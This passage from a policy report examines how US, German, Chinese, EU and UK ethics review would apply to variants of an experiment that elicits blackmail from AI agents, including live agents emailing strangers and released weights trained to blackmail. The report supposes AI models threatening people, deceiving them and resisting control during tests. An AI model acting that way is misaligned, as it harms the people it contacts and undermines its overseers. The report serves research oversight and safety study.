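The distinction between the first two versions is a reasonable reading of the regulation, but it lets a group weaken the board's claim to authority by recording less about the people its agent threatens. Recording less doesn't make the threats less frightening, and it makes harm harder to detect, since a discarded reply might have been a request for help.

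A 2016 SACHRP recommendation gives some support for treating all the recipients as subjects. It concerned trials that assign whole groups, such as hospitals or villages, to an intervention, and it advised treating people exposed to the intervention as human subjects even if the researchers collect no data from them. By analogy, people whom researchers deliberately expose to an agent's messages would be subjects even if nobody reads their replies. The analogy is weaker for people the agent finds on its own, and a board may decline to follow the recommendation in either case.

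### Risks to people who are not subjects

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) returns to people outside the definition of a human subject. It uses the term "non-subjects" because "bystander" ordinarily suggests someone physically present, whereas research can harm people at a distance. Most of its examples are medical, such as the sexual partner of a person testing an experimental contraceptive. But it also discusses researchers whose wearable cameras record passers-by, a case closer to that of an AI agent that reads a stranger's messages.

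Federal rules barely address people who are affected by a study but are not its subjects, and the approval criteria leave them out. The regulation requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others", but it doesn't tell boards to protect those others in advance. SACHRP found nothing in the regulations that prohibits boards from doing so, and reported that many already do. It also cited as a precedent the reparations that the US government paid to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had enrolled only men.

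The committee recommended that boards identify risks to people who are not research subjects and try to minimise them, particularly where those people do not know about the risk and cannot protect themselves. To keep the task manageable, it said boards should review these risks only when they exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. It suggested assessing each risk by its probability, magnitude, foreseeability and "causal proximity", meaning how directly the harm results from the research. Where another university body has better expertise, the board should be able to rely on that body's review.

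The recipients in Variant D meet most of these tests. They do not know about the experiment, so they cannot avoid it. Fraudulent email is common enough that a board might consider a crude scam an ordinary risk, but a threat to reveal a true secret is much more serious. The harm is foreseeable because the experiment tests whether the agent will make such threats. The LessWrong rerun of Anthropic's scenarios showed that its probability varies greatly between models. A board could ask the group to run Variant A first and use the results to estimate how often a live agent would send a threat.

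Causal proximity is harder to judge. In SACHRP's example, a research participant infects a relative. The infection is a direct result of the study, but if the relative then has a toxic reaction to an off-label treatment, that reaction is too remote for the board to consider. By this standard, the recipient's fear is clearly direct. Blackmail works by making the victim act, so a board would seem to be too narrow if it treated a later resignation or divorce as remote because the recipient chose it. If the agent demands that an engineer resign and the engineer does, the resignation is the intended result of the threat.

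The committee also distinguished these risks from the long-range effects that boards may not consider. A threat that reaches a real person during the study is an immediate effect of running it.

Checking on a recipient does not necessarily make them a research subject. In SACHRP's view, collecting information about someone solely to assess their exposure to research risk is generally not research, because it does not aim at generalisable knowledge. A group could therefore phone everyone its agent had threatened, explain what had happened and ask whether they were all right. This reasoning would no longer apply if the group published their answers as a finding.

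A serious limitation of these recommendations is that they apply only when a board is reviewing research involving human subjects, because the committee was asked how boards should treat non-subjects during that review. If Variant D has no human subjects, no such review takes place and the recommendations do not apply. If the group adds a paid participant to play the executive, as in Variant B, the board has a study to review and can consider the strangers too, so the strangers would be better protected because of a participant who has no connection to them.

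A university could remove this anomaly by requiring review of any experiment in which an AI can contact outsiders. SACHRP recommended that boards consider adopting a formal policy on reviewing risks to people who are not subjects, and it rejected the view that worries about mission creep justify ignoring these people. A written policy would also help a board respond to a researcher who objected that the federal approval criteria mention only subjects.

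### Deceiving machines and deceiving people

Nearly every elicitation experiment deceives somebody or something. In Variant A, the researchers tell a model that it works for a company that does not exist. Few people would think this needs the same justification as lying to an employee, and Xiao and colleagues offer an argument from computer security for treating the two differently. Their concern with deception comes largely from respect for persons, the principle that researchers should treat people as capable of making their own decisions. A login page or a recommendation algorithm does not decide whether to take part in research, so they regard deceiving machines as "less directly problematic" than deceiving people. However, they still count indirect deception of people as deception of people.

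Studies that use fake social-media accounts illustrate the difference. In one that Xiao and colleagues discuss, researchers created eight Twitter accounts to study how the site's algorithm changed what each account was shown. In another, researchers used 102 automated accounts to connect with more than 8,000 real Facebook users who did not know the accounts were fake. The two studies used similar software, but only the second was designed to mislead people. Xiao and colleagues say that work like the second study would ideally have IRB review, and that the users should learn the truth afterwards.

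The caveat matters because a system that looks technical often involves people. The Minnesota experiment could work only if a maintainer believed that a stranger was trying to help, even though the researchers could describe their target as the patching process and the patches were code. A live agent that submits malicious code or writes to a helpdesk raises the same issue. The researchers may be interested only in the model and may have lied only to it, but if it then lies to a maintainer, a person has been deceived as a result of the experiment.

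Xiao and colleagues would allow deception in security research under three conditions. Researchers must use the least deceptive method that works, the knowledge gained must be worth the deception, and bystanders must face minimal or no harm. In their view, deception that significantly harms bystanders is never justified. Some of the studies they describe show how to protect bystanders. Researchers who tested for discrimination in Facebook's job advertising used only real vacancies, so that nobody would waste time on an invented job. To test a system that rates websites, others uploaded files from which they had removed the malicious code, and worked with a security company to isolate the effects.

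Variant D as described fails that condition because the agent can send a real threat to anyone. The group could restrict the email tool to addresses that its members control, or have a person approve each message before the agent sends it. Either change would protect outsiders, and the first would bring the experiment back close to Variant A.

Meeting these ethical conditions does not establish that an experiment is legal. Xiao and colleagues warn that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that an IRB deals with it. US wire fraud law, for example, covers online deception that is intended to defraud and would deprive the victim of money or property, and the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can be property. An agent that tricks an employee into handing over company secrets could therefore create a legal problem for the researchers even if they never profit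 from it. It is less clear how the law would treat researchers who did not intend the deception, and a determination that the employee is not a human subject would not resolve this.

The requirement to use the least deceptive method also casts doubt on the main reason for running Variant D, which is to make the test convincing to the model. The researchers can do that without delivering the model's email by using a mailbox that behaves like a real one, perhaps with a team member writing the replies. A real recipient is useful mainly when the researchers want to know how people respond to the agent, and in that case the recipients are human subjects and the board has authority.

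Experiments that depend on the open internet, with its unpredictable websites and strangers' software projects, are an exception. Nobody can build a complete copy of the internet, and a model may notice a partial one. The UK institute's trials suggest that open access can reveal behaviour researchers did not anticipate, which is a good scientific reason to allow it. With open access, however, researchers are also least able to predict whom the agent will contact, and a US board has the weakest grounds for classifying those people as human subjects.

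## University dual-use committees in the United States

Federal policy gives US dual-use committees authority only over biology, so none of the five variants of the blackmail test would have to go before one. An IRB reviewing Variant E may not consider whether a criminal will use the released weights for extortion, which is the kind of misuse dual-use committees exist to consider.

In biology, a study of why a virus spreads easily may help both people who design vaccines and people who want to start an epidemic. The US government gave universities a part in overseeing such research because they know the work in their own laboratories best, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from the health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response.

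### From a list of pathogens to a funding ban

A 2012 policy set rules for how federal agencies oversee dual-use research, and a 2014 policy added duties for universities and other institutions. Both applied only to projects that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and fell into at least one of seven categories of experiment.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) expanded federal oversight. Category 1 combined a longer list of agents with nine experimental outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or harder to detect. Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and added a review by the federal department that funded the work. In both categories, the researcher made the first assessment. The university's committee, which the policy calls an institutional review entity, then confirmed or corrected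 it and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency decided whether the benefits justified the remaining risks.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, reported that universities had been waiting for instructions from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the research the policy covered. On 5 May, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy and an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the order superseded the agency's implementation of the 2024 policy. NIH later gave its grant holders until 30 June 2025 to check their projects for such research.

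The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and the government released it eight days later. It replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies and the 2017 guidance on potential pandemic pathogens.

### What the 2026 policy restricts

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines life sciences research as "the study or use of living organisms, viruses, or their products". The definition covers every discipline and application of biology, including bioinformatics. The policy restricts two categories of this research.

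Research with a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also significantly harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund this work. They may fund research that has only the potential to lead to such an outcome, but a new federal body, the independent third-party review body, must first review it to confirm that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

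The other category is international research of concern. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or person of concern. Some other research in countries with inadequate oversight needs a risk assessment before agencies may fund it.

The policy no longer relies on a list of pathogens. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy applies to all biological agents used in life sciences research. It also covers a broad range of consequences, including damage to the economy or national security, and information itself can count as a hazard. A released model that helps blackmailers could fit that description of harm, but the restriction would not apply because the harm has to come from research with a biological agent.

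### The committee's work

Before applying for federal money, a researcher must state in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, the researcher and the review entity jointly write an initial risk-benefit analysis that must cover possible harm to society.

If an agency is considering the proposal, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan may include tighter cybersecurity, limits on access to materials, and notice to a journal before the researchers submit a manuscript. The agency passes these documents to the federal review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, but the agency makes the funding decision. Once the agency funds the project, the committee oversees the plan, reviews it at least once a year and keeps the records. If the work turns out to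 meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the committee, the university's designated contact and the agency within 24 hours.

A committee needs at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review dual-use projects, and none may have a conflict of interest in the work. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of their biosafety committee, but it neither requires nor recommends expertise in machine learning. The federal review body must include experts in cybersecurity, ethics and many other fields, so it would probably review a software experiment better than most university committees, but it receives only biological proposals.

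An agency can punish violations by revoking current funding and barring a researcher or institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years, and it can treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue over false statements made to obtain federal money. The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered.

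### Deadlines and missing guidance

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the federal review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Universities have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to establish their committees, name a contact and start annual training.

NIH does not appear to have met the November date. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still placed the policy among future changes and listed no NIH guidance for it. The list was otherwise current, with NIH guidance on synthetic DNA from 13 November and another NIH notice from 16 November. Another agency could have published guidance that the list missed. The policy is also inconsistent about the deadline. Its opening section allows agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for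 Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120. Projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused.

Guidance would help even biologists. CITI Program, which provides training in research compliance, noticed that one section requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with gain-of-function potential, while another requires one at any institution with federal life sciences funding. A university with a large computer science department and a little federally funded biology may therefore not know whether it needs a committee. ASPR calls the new policy a "single, clear standard", but *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that some scientists, including supporters of tighter regulation, fear its vague wording will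 make the rules harder to follow.

### Computational research and AI models

The U.S. Government's 2024 policy did not require oversight of research done entirely on a computer, which biologists call "in silico" research, but it encouraged universities to oversee some of it voluntarily, whoever paid for it. This advice mentioned AI and applied to research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a new biological agent or toxin, or of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. A university following it would weigh the risks and benefits, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results responsibly.

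The 2026 policy drops that encouragement. Under it, purely computational research, including developing models and even designing new biological agents, "is not prohibited" unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent resulting from that work, if doing so would count as actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

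The policy can cover research that it does not prohibit. It defines life sciences research to include bioinformatics, and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must check all their life sciences research against the restricted categories. A biologist training a model to design proteins may therefore have to do the check, though it should usually be short, since software alone is not research with a biological agent.

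The policy also creates an interagency group, but only to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. The group has no power to review a university's project, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described it as a new oversight body that will review the technology's use.

This weakens the position of a committee that wants to examine AI models. Under the 2024 text, it could have cited federal advice to a reluctant researcher, but only if the model involved biology. Now it would have to rely on the university's own rules.

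### The blackmail test under the 2026 policy

Variant A is the easiest to classify. The group studies a language model in an invented company and uses no living organisms, so the project is not life sciences research, whether or not a federal agency funds it.

Variant B is harder to classify because its paid participants are living organisms, and the definition, read literally, might include any study of people. An agency would probably not read it that way, because the rest of the definition refers to biology and its methods. Even if it did, the project would not be gain-of-function research without a biological agent. The literal reading would matter mainly for a federally funded group that ran its sessions in a country of concern, because the ban on research covered by the definition there does not depend on a biological agent.

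The policy's biological agents are microorganisms, toxins, infectious material and components of these. This excludes the real emails in Variant C, even if they discuss somebody's illness. It also excludes computer viruses, so the agent in Variant D would not be using a biological agent if it sent malicious code to the strangers it can reach.

Variant E best fits the everyday idea of dual-use research. The 2024 policy defined dual-use research as legitimate research whose products people can use "for benevolent or harmful purposes", which describes a downloadable blackmail model well. But that policy regulated only a biological subset of such research, and the 2026 policy does not define dual-use research, so a group could release the weights without asking the committee.

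### Adding biology

Setting the story in a virology laboratory would not change the result. The invented executive could become an invented virologist, and the secret could be about a faked experiment, but the emails would still be fictional and nobody would handle a virus.

Suppose instead that the AI agent demands a real method for making a virus resistant to drugs, or writes one itself. The transcript could be dangerous, and the group would be unwise to publish it in full. The policy does not prohibit the work, because it is still purely computational. The 2024 advice would not clearly have applied either, unless the study produced a model that directly enabled someone to design such a virus. The policy would apply if the group planned to test the method in a laboratory.

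A sabotage test with real laboratory equipment could also fall under the policy. In such a test, an agent running an automated laboratory might have both a motive and an opportunity to alter an experiment on a live pathogen. If specialists would see a non-trivial chance that its changes make the pathogen resistant to treatment, and the consequences could be serious enough, the project is at least potential gain-of-function research. The researcher would have to involve the committee before applying for federal funds. Together they would need a plan to prevent the dangerous result, perhaps by using a harmless organism or by simulating the equipment, which would make the experiment similar to Variant A.

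A biosafety committee, which reviews laboratory hazards at many universities, might also have authority over that experiment. NIH (2026) has proposed extending these committees' work from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to a wider range of biohazards, including unmodified agents that cause human disease. The draft applies to biomedical research in laboratory settings, so it would not cover any of the original five variants.

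### Extending a committee's remit

A university can ask its dual-use committee to review AI experiments even though federal policy does not require it. The 2012 and 2014 policies left institutions free to examine other life sciences research, without federal oversight of the extra work. The 2024 policy encouraged them to include research "in which other fields converge with biology". Neither provision extended to a blackmail test with no biology in it, but a university can make rules for its own staff without federal prompting. Marymount University, on its own authority, already requires IRB review of AI research without human subjects.

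No US university appears to have publicly extended its dual-use committee's remit to experiments on AI deception, though a committee may have advised on such an experiment informally. Germany's committees for security-relevant research are a closer precedent because they can also review research outside biology.

The case for an extension is strongest for Variant E. Dual-use committees are used to asking whether a result would help a malicious person do more than they already can, and whether researchers can share it in a safer form. For the blackmail model, a committee might recommend giving the weights only to laboratories that work on detection, or publishing the test results without the training examples.

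The main difficulty is the members' expertise. Five microbiologists may be excellent judges of a virus experiment but no better placed than an IRB to judge what a blackmail model adds to the open models already available. The university would have to recruit people with that expertise, perhaps from the department whose work they would review. It would have to do this while the committee adjusts to new federal duties that carry heavy penalties. Biosafety officers had already found even the 2024 policy confusing.

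The university would also have to choose which federal approach to borrow. Under the 2024 policy, an agency could approve risky work if the benefits justified it. The 2026 policy prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research, and its mitigation plans are meant to keep projects from reaching that category. Copying the newer approach could mean banning Variant E if its release might cause serious harm, even if it would help people build detectors. Weighing risks against benefits seems more sensible here, because researchers who study how to detect deception sometimes need a model that deceives.

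Variant A gives the committee much less to do, because the group uses commercially available models and the main thing it might withhold is the scenario. Requiring a full assessment for every such test would take up a small laboratory's time and prevent little harm. A university could limit the extension to projects that release a model trained to deceive or publish a method for making one.

### Export controls

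Neither federal policy overrides US export controls, which restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad, or sharing some of it with foreign nationals inside the country. Export lawyers use "dual-use" mainly for items with both civilian and military applications, so the 2024 policy included a warning that its use of the term does not indicate which export rules apply. A blackmail model can be dual-use in the ordinary sense without being on any export control list.

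Most university elicitation experiments probably fall outside the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations, because of the fundamental research exclusion. The exclusion covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted publication restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The scenario and results of Variant A would normally qualify. The regulations also exclude most software and information already public, which would usually include weights that anyone can download, as in Variant E.

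The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled equipment or confidential information that the group brings into the project. It also does not permit the group to ship controlled hardware abroad. For an elicitation experiment, the most likely problem is an agreement with an AI company. If the company provides an unreleased model and keeps the right to block publication, the group may lose the exclusion. Sharing controlled technical details with a foreign student could then require a licence. A short delay for the company to check the paper for its own confidential information does not normally cause this problem, nor does paying for ordinary access to a public model.

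## Review rules outside the United States

US review rules apply to research on human subjects or in biology, so they miss Variant A, the blackmail test in an invented company, and usually Variant E, the release of a model trained to blackmail. German dual-use committees ask whether someone could misuse a study's results, and Chinese ethics committees ask whether the work poses an ethical risk. Either question can apply to an AI experiment with no participants or pathogens, so the gap in US review comes from the wording of the rules rather than the nature of the research.

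A broad rule can still be weak in practice. German committees, for example, only give advice and have reported very few computer science cases. The table gives the likely position of Variants A and E and of Variant D, in which the agent can email strangers.

| Where | What triggers review | Is the decision binding? | Variants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Possible misuse of the results, in any discipline | No | E clearly, D probably, A rarely |
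| China | Possible risk to people, public order or the environment | Yes | D clearly, E probably, A only if someone sees a risk |
| European Union | Horizon Europe funding; the AI Act sends no experiment to an ethics committee | Depends on the terms of the grant | Depends on the funding; the AI Act leaves D uncertain |
| United Kingdom | Mostly the university's own policy | Depends on the university | Depends on the policy |

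### Germany

Germany's system also began with pathogen research. In 2011, experiments that made bird flu transmissible between mammals set off an international argument about dual-use research. According to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, that argument led to a joint committee of the German Research Foundation (DFG), a major research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. The two organisations recommended that research institutions set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, from the German initials). They extended the idea beyond biology, while US policymakers did not.

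*Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, DFG and Leopoldina's guide for ethics committees on security-relevant research, defines research as security-relevant if it may produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. The research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage could be considerable. Misuse is direct if it requires no substantial further steps, which depends on the skills, equipment and time a misuser would need. According to the guide, such risks exist in nearly every discipline, and one of its examples is social science that makes disinformation campaigns more efficient.

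By the end of 2025 Germany had more than 120 KEFs or similar bodies, which advised over 300 research institutions. Most of these institutions use a committee that deals mainly with security-relevant research, and about a third rely on a general research ethics committee. At the University of Hamburg, the informatics department's ethics committee asks about participants' welfare, data protection and dual-use potential in the same questionnaire, so a group there could describe every variant of the blackmail test on one form.

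DFG and Leopoldina also publish a model statute, which they revised in December 2025 and which each institution can adapt. Under the model, a KEF has at least five members from different disciplines, and these should include a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology. A case goes through these steps:

1. Researchers should apply before they start a potentially security-relevant project, or as soon as they notice such a risk in a project already under way. The committee can also open a case itself after a tip, and staff must then answer its questions truthfully and provide relevant documents.
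2. The chair makes a preliminary assessment, normally within two weeks. If the project is not security-relevant or the risks are insignificant, the committee can clear it by a unanimous vote.
3. Otherwise the committee discusses the project in a formal procedure that should take no more than four weeks. It can commission expert opinions, and the researchers can respond and submit their own.
4. The committee clears the project, clears it with conditions or advises against it.

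Under the model statute, a KEF's decision is an aid to the researchers' own ethical judgement and does not bind them. The Zurich committee's advice on the Reddit experiment similarly had no legal force. However, the KEF sends its decision to the institution's leadership, and publishers and funders increasingly ask for such opinions. A group that released its blackmail model against advice could find the work harder to publish.

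Variant E fits the German definition well. Somebody who downloads the weights could misuse them fairly directly, with little more than a computer and a list of email addresses. The committee would also consider whether comparable material is already public and what harm might result from not doing the research. The second question matters here because other laboratories want to use the model to build detectors. One option in the guide is to share sensitive results only on request or only with particular people, which would suit model weights.

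A researcher could reasonably decide that Variant A needs no application. The experiment produces transcripts and perhaps a new scenario, and Anthropic has already published the code for a similar one. If the researcher applied anyway, the committee could probably clear the project at the preliminary stage.

Variant D is harder to place because the definition concerns misuse of what a study produces, whereas a threat to a stranger is harm from running the study. However, under the guide, danger from carrying out a project is also a reason for concern, and the committee decides whether the project as a whole is ethically acceptable. A KEF could therefore probably examine the working email tool. If an ordinary ethics committee might also be responsible and the rules do not settle the matter, the model statute requires the KEF to contact that committee and agree on who will take the case. This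 takes little effort and means the researcher does not have to work out the answer alone.

The committees' caseload is small. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert counted at least 124 cases, of which nine ended in outright negative advice. In 2022 and 2023, 11 committees advised on at least 30 projects. Seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science; respondents did not give a field for the other 15. The true total is probably higher, since only about half of the institutions' contacts answered. Committees took one week to three months to handle an enquiry.

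The report gives no details of the two computer science projects, so either could have involved AI. Its appendix discusses AI, including software that finds security flaws and software that identifies toxic molecules, but these examples come from published studies, not from the committees' files. Some members of the joint committee used the toxic-molecule study to rehearse a KEF review. The report describes no review of an elicitation experiment, real or simulated. As written, the German rules cover some of these experiments, but there is no public example of a committee applying them to one.

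There are several possible reasons for this. Respondents often didn't describe the research itself, probably for confidentiality. Researchers may also not know whom to ask, since the contact persons rated their own committee's visibility below 50% on average. The two projects that committees advised against entirely in 2022 and 2023 raised different concerns. One looked to the committee like an arms collaboration, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. A KEF that mostly handles questions about foreign partners and export controls may have little practice in judging how a blackmailer could use a language model.

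### China

Unlike Germany, which offers advice, China requires approval. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. The measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, as well as work that "do[es] not directly involve human beings or laboratory animals" but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A Chinese committee therefore still has to consider whether a project is risky when it involves no human subjects, whereas a US board's review under the Common Rule ends once it finds none.

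An organisation that works in fields such as AI, medicine or the life sciences must have an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, people with a background in ethics or law, and someone from outside the organisation. The authorities can penalise a researcher or institution that starts work without the required approval, though other laws set the penalties.

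In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments added rules specifically for AI. In the unofficial translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), they read more like a licensing procedure than optional guidance, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) described them as a trial guideline. The rules apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, and they add human dignity to the 2023 list of things at stake.

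The project leader applies to the institution's AI ethics committee. If the institution has no suitable committee, the application goes to a service centre, an outside body that reviews projects for others. The leader must describe the algorithms, data, testing methods and expected uses, assess the ethical risks, and supply an emergency plan. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it, with more time for complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee normally checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

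Research that is no riskier than everyday life can go through a simplified review, which may need only two committee members. If they disagree or have doubts, the case goes to a full meeting of at least five members.

Some projects also need a second review by government-appointed experts, who have another 30 days. The 2026 list of these projects has three entries, all of which closely follow entries on the longer 2023 list:

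- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

None of the three items on the list was written with AI deception in mind, and all refer to developing a system. A group that runs a commercial model through a blackmail scenario is testing a system someone else developed, so it could argue that the list does not apply. It could not argue this for Variant E, where it trains its own model. A model that only writes threats to individuals probably cannot mobilise the public, but one trained to deceive people more generally might, and it would then need the second review.

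The main difficulty with Variant A is deciding whether it requires review. The executive is fictional, so no real person's dignity is at stake, and the messages go to a log file. A project leader could conclude that the experiment poses no ethical risk under the rules. A cautious leader might apply anyway, since the penalty for skipping a required review is worse than the inconvenience of an unnecessary one. The application would probably get the simplified procedure.

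Variant D almost certainly requires approval. An agent that can threaten real people puts their dignity at risk, and perhaps public order too, whether or not the researchers record the recipients' reactions. In the US, recording those reactions may determine whether the recipients count as human subjects. A Chinese committee could refuse to let the group connect the email tool.

However, the review criteria do not suit this research well. Committees must consider whether users can control a system and intervene in its operation. An elicitation experiment gives a model the chance to escape or resist control, so a reviewer who applies this criterion literally could object to the behaviour the group wants to study. It would be more sensible to apply the criterion to the test environment and check whether the researchers can stop the agent before its message reaches anyone.

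The criteria also apply less directly to Variant E than the German definition does. Applicants must assess the risks of the technology's "expected application", and the group neither expects nor wants it to be used for extortion. The committee must weigh the project's overall risks against its benefits, so it can ask about misuse, but the criteria don't require it to.

The 2026 rules also do not make entirely clear which universities need an AI ethics committee. Geopolitechs reads them as requiring one at every university, research institution and company engaged in AI development. But the provision refers to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only where the research involves sensitive areas. A small computer science department could read that as an exemption.

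A pilot programme in China may settle some of these points. China's industry ministry started it in May 2026 in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme is due to produce at least five standards and a database of ethics risk cases, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a notice from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. If the database is public and includes an experiment like Variant A, researchers will be able to see whether committees treat an invented victim as an ethical risk.

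### The European Union

The EU regulates AI products much more closely than AI experiments. Its AI Act bans marketing or deploying systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm. But Starace and colleagues point out that the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, and that the European Commission's guidelines exclude systems developed solely to study deceptive stimuli. They accept that researchers need this freedom but want it to come with safeguards.

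The exemption also fits a model that a university trains for its own study better than the commercial models that most elicitation experiments test. The Act, in a passage that Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert quote, excludes AI that developers create and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", whereas companies developed the commercial models for sale. This difference hardly matters for Variant A, because the prohibition concerns harm to people and the only person the agent threatens is fictional.

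It could matter for Variant D, in which the group connects a commercial model to a working email account, because a recipient who believes the threat might resign or pay. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, write that the Act does not directly cover scientific research but will affect it, because researchers need to develop tools they can test and use in the real world. A university lawyer would have to decide whether a live blackmail test is exempt research or a prohibited use, and it would be unwise to switch on the email tool before then.

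In Variant E, publication might end the exemption, which covers work done before a system reaches the market. The group would give the weights to other laboratories for free, and it is debatable whether that counts as placing a model on the market. Either way, the Act would not require ethics committee review of the experiment, since its rules are mainly for developers and users of AI systems. The exemption also doesn't replace other reviews, so a German KEF can still advise against the release.

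Projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, go through separate ethics and misuse checks. These checks come with the funding, so a group that pays for the same experiment from its university's budget avoids them.

Variant E is an obvious candidate for a misuse check because a criminal could use the weights. Variant D raises the question of what happens to the people the agent contacts. Reviewers would have much less to object to in Variant A.

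### The United Kingdom

British universities largely decide what their own research ethics committees review, at least outside health research. The government has so far preferred voluntary AI guidelines and existing regulators to new legislation. A university could therefore require committee review for all elicitation experiments, or for none, without a change in the law.

Tradition may restrict these committees more than any rule does. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a report with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on how committees handle AI research. According to Times Higher Education, the report found that review still centred on participants' privacy and consent, a habit inherited from biomedicine. Committees had approved controversial work such as facial recognition that claims to identify gay people. The German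 joint committee cites a study of that sort as an example of research that others could misuse. A committee that looks only at how researchers obtained the photographs may see nothing wrong with such a project, and could approve Variant E for the same reason.

Oxford has described in unusual detail how it went about revising its ethics review system. Its Central University Research Ethics Committee sets policy, and subcommittees review applications. In 2023 the central committee began to examine whether its procedures suited the growing volume of AI research. In March 2024 it held a half-day workshop with a university network on AI in health and care, where computer scientists, clinicians, lawyers, philosophers and committee members discussed what worked, what did not and what might help.

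Kerasidou and colleagues, who all took part, report general agreement that AI does not need a separate ethical framework. Participants thought the familiar principles still applied and existing committees were a good basis for review. Their concerns were mostly about how the committees work.

One concern was that AI techniques change so quickly that the best method for a study may be different by the time the committee approves it. The problem is acute for elicitation experiments, because a developer can release a new model while the application is pending, and readers will want results for that model. The participants suggested faster review and a panel of specialists whom subcommittees could consult. They also proposed a "rolling review" for projects likely to change substantially. This might let a group add a new model without reapplying, but it could equally mean more paperwork over the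 life of a project. Oxford planned to find out whether its existing amendments and annual reports could serve the same purpose.

Some participants worried instead that committees would be too strict because AI is new. Oxford reviews low-risk projects through a small group, often the chair and the secretariat, and sends high-risk ones to the full committee. The criteria include vulnerable participants, possible harm and the use of deception. Treating every AI project as high-risk would delay research without protecting anyone. This could happen with Variant A, because an application that mentions blackmail and deception sounds like a case for the full committee, even though the experiment deceives only a language model.

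The workshop discussion closest to Variant E was about adversarial learning, in which researchers attack a system with malicious inputs to make it more robust. Participants talked about the risk of building "bad" AI to train "good" AI. They concluded that a committee should consider the type of AI and its role in the project rather than give all AI research the same risk rating. Under that approach, a blackmail model kept on a university server to train a detector would deserve a different rating from one that anybody can download.

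The participants also asked whether ethics committees should consider the wider social and political effects of research. US boards are not allowed to count such effects as risks when they approve a study. Oxford is free to do so, but it found this suggestion harder to act on than the others. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and the bodies that approve new technologies may be better placed to judge some of these effects. Under Variant E, nobody might judge them, since a small group may have no outside funder and does not need anyone's approval to upload a model.

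The article is evidence of what a selected group at one university thought, and it has no figures on how long AI projects wait or how often committees overreact. It also doesn't specify whether Oxford requires review for a project without participants, or what happens to a researcher who goes ahead without approval, so a group planning Variant A would have to ask about both.

When the article appeared in December 2025, Oxford was setting up the specialist panel and a register of studies that develop or use AI. The article mentions no elicitation experiments. The register could show whether any such experiments reach a committee, if researchers whose only subject is a language model think to apply for review.

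## Conference ethics review

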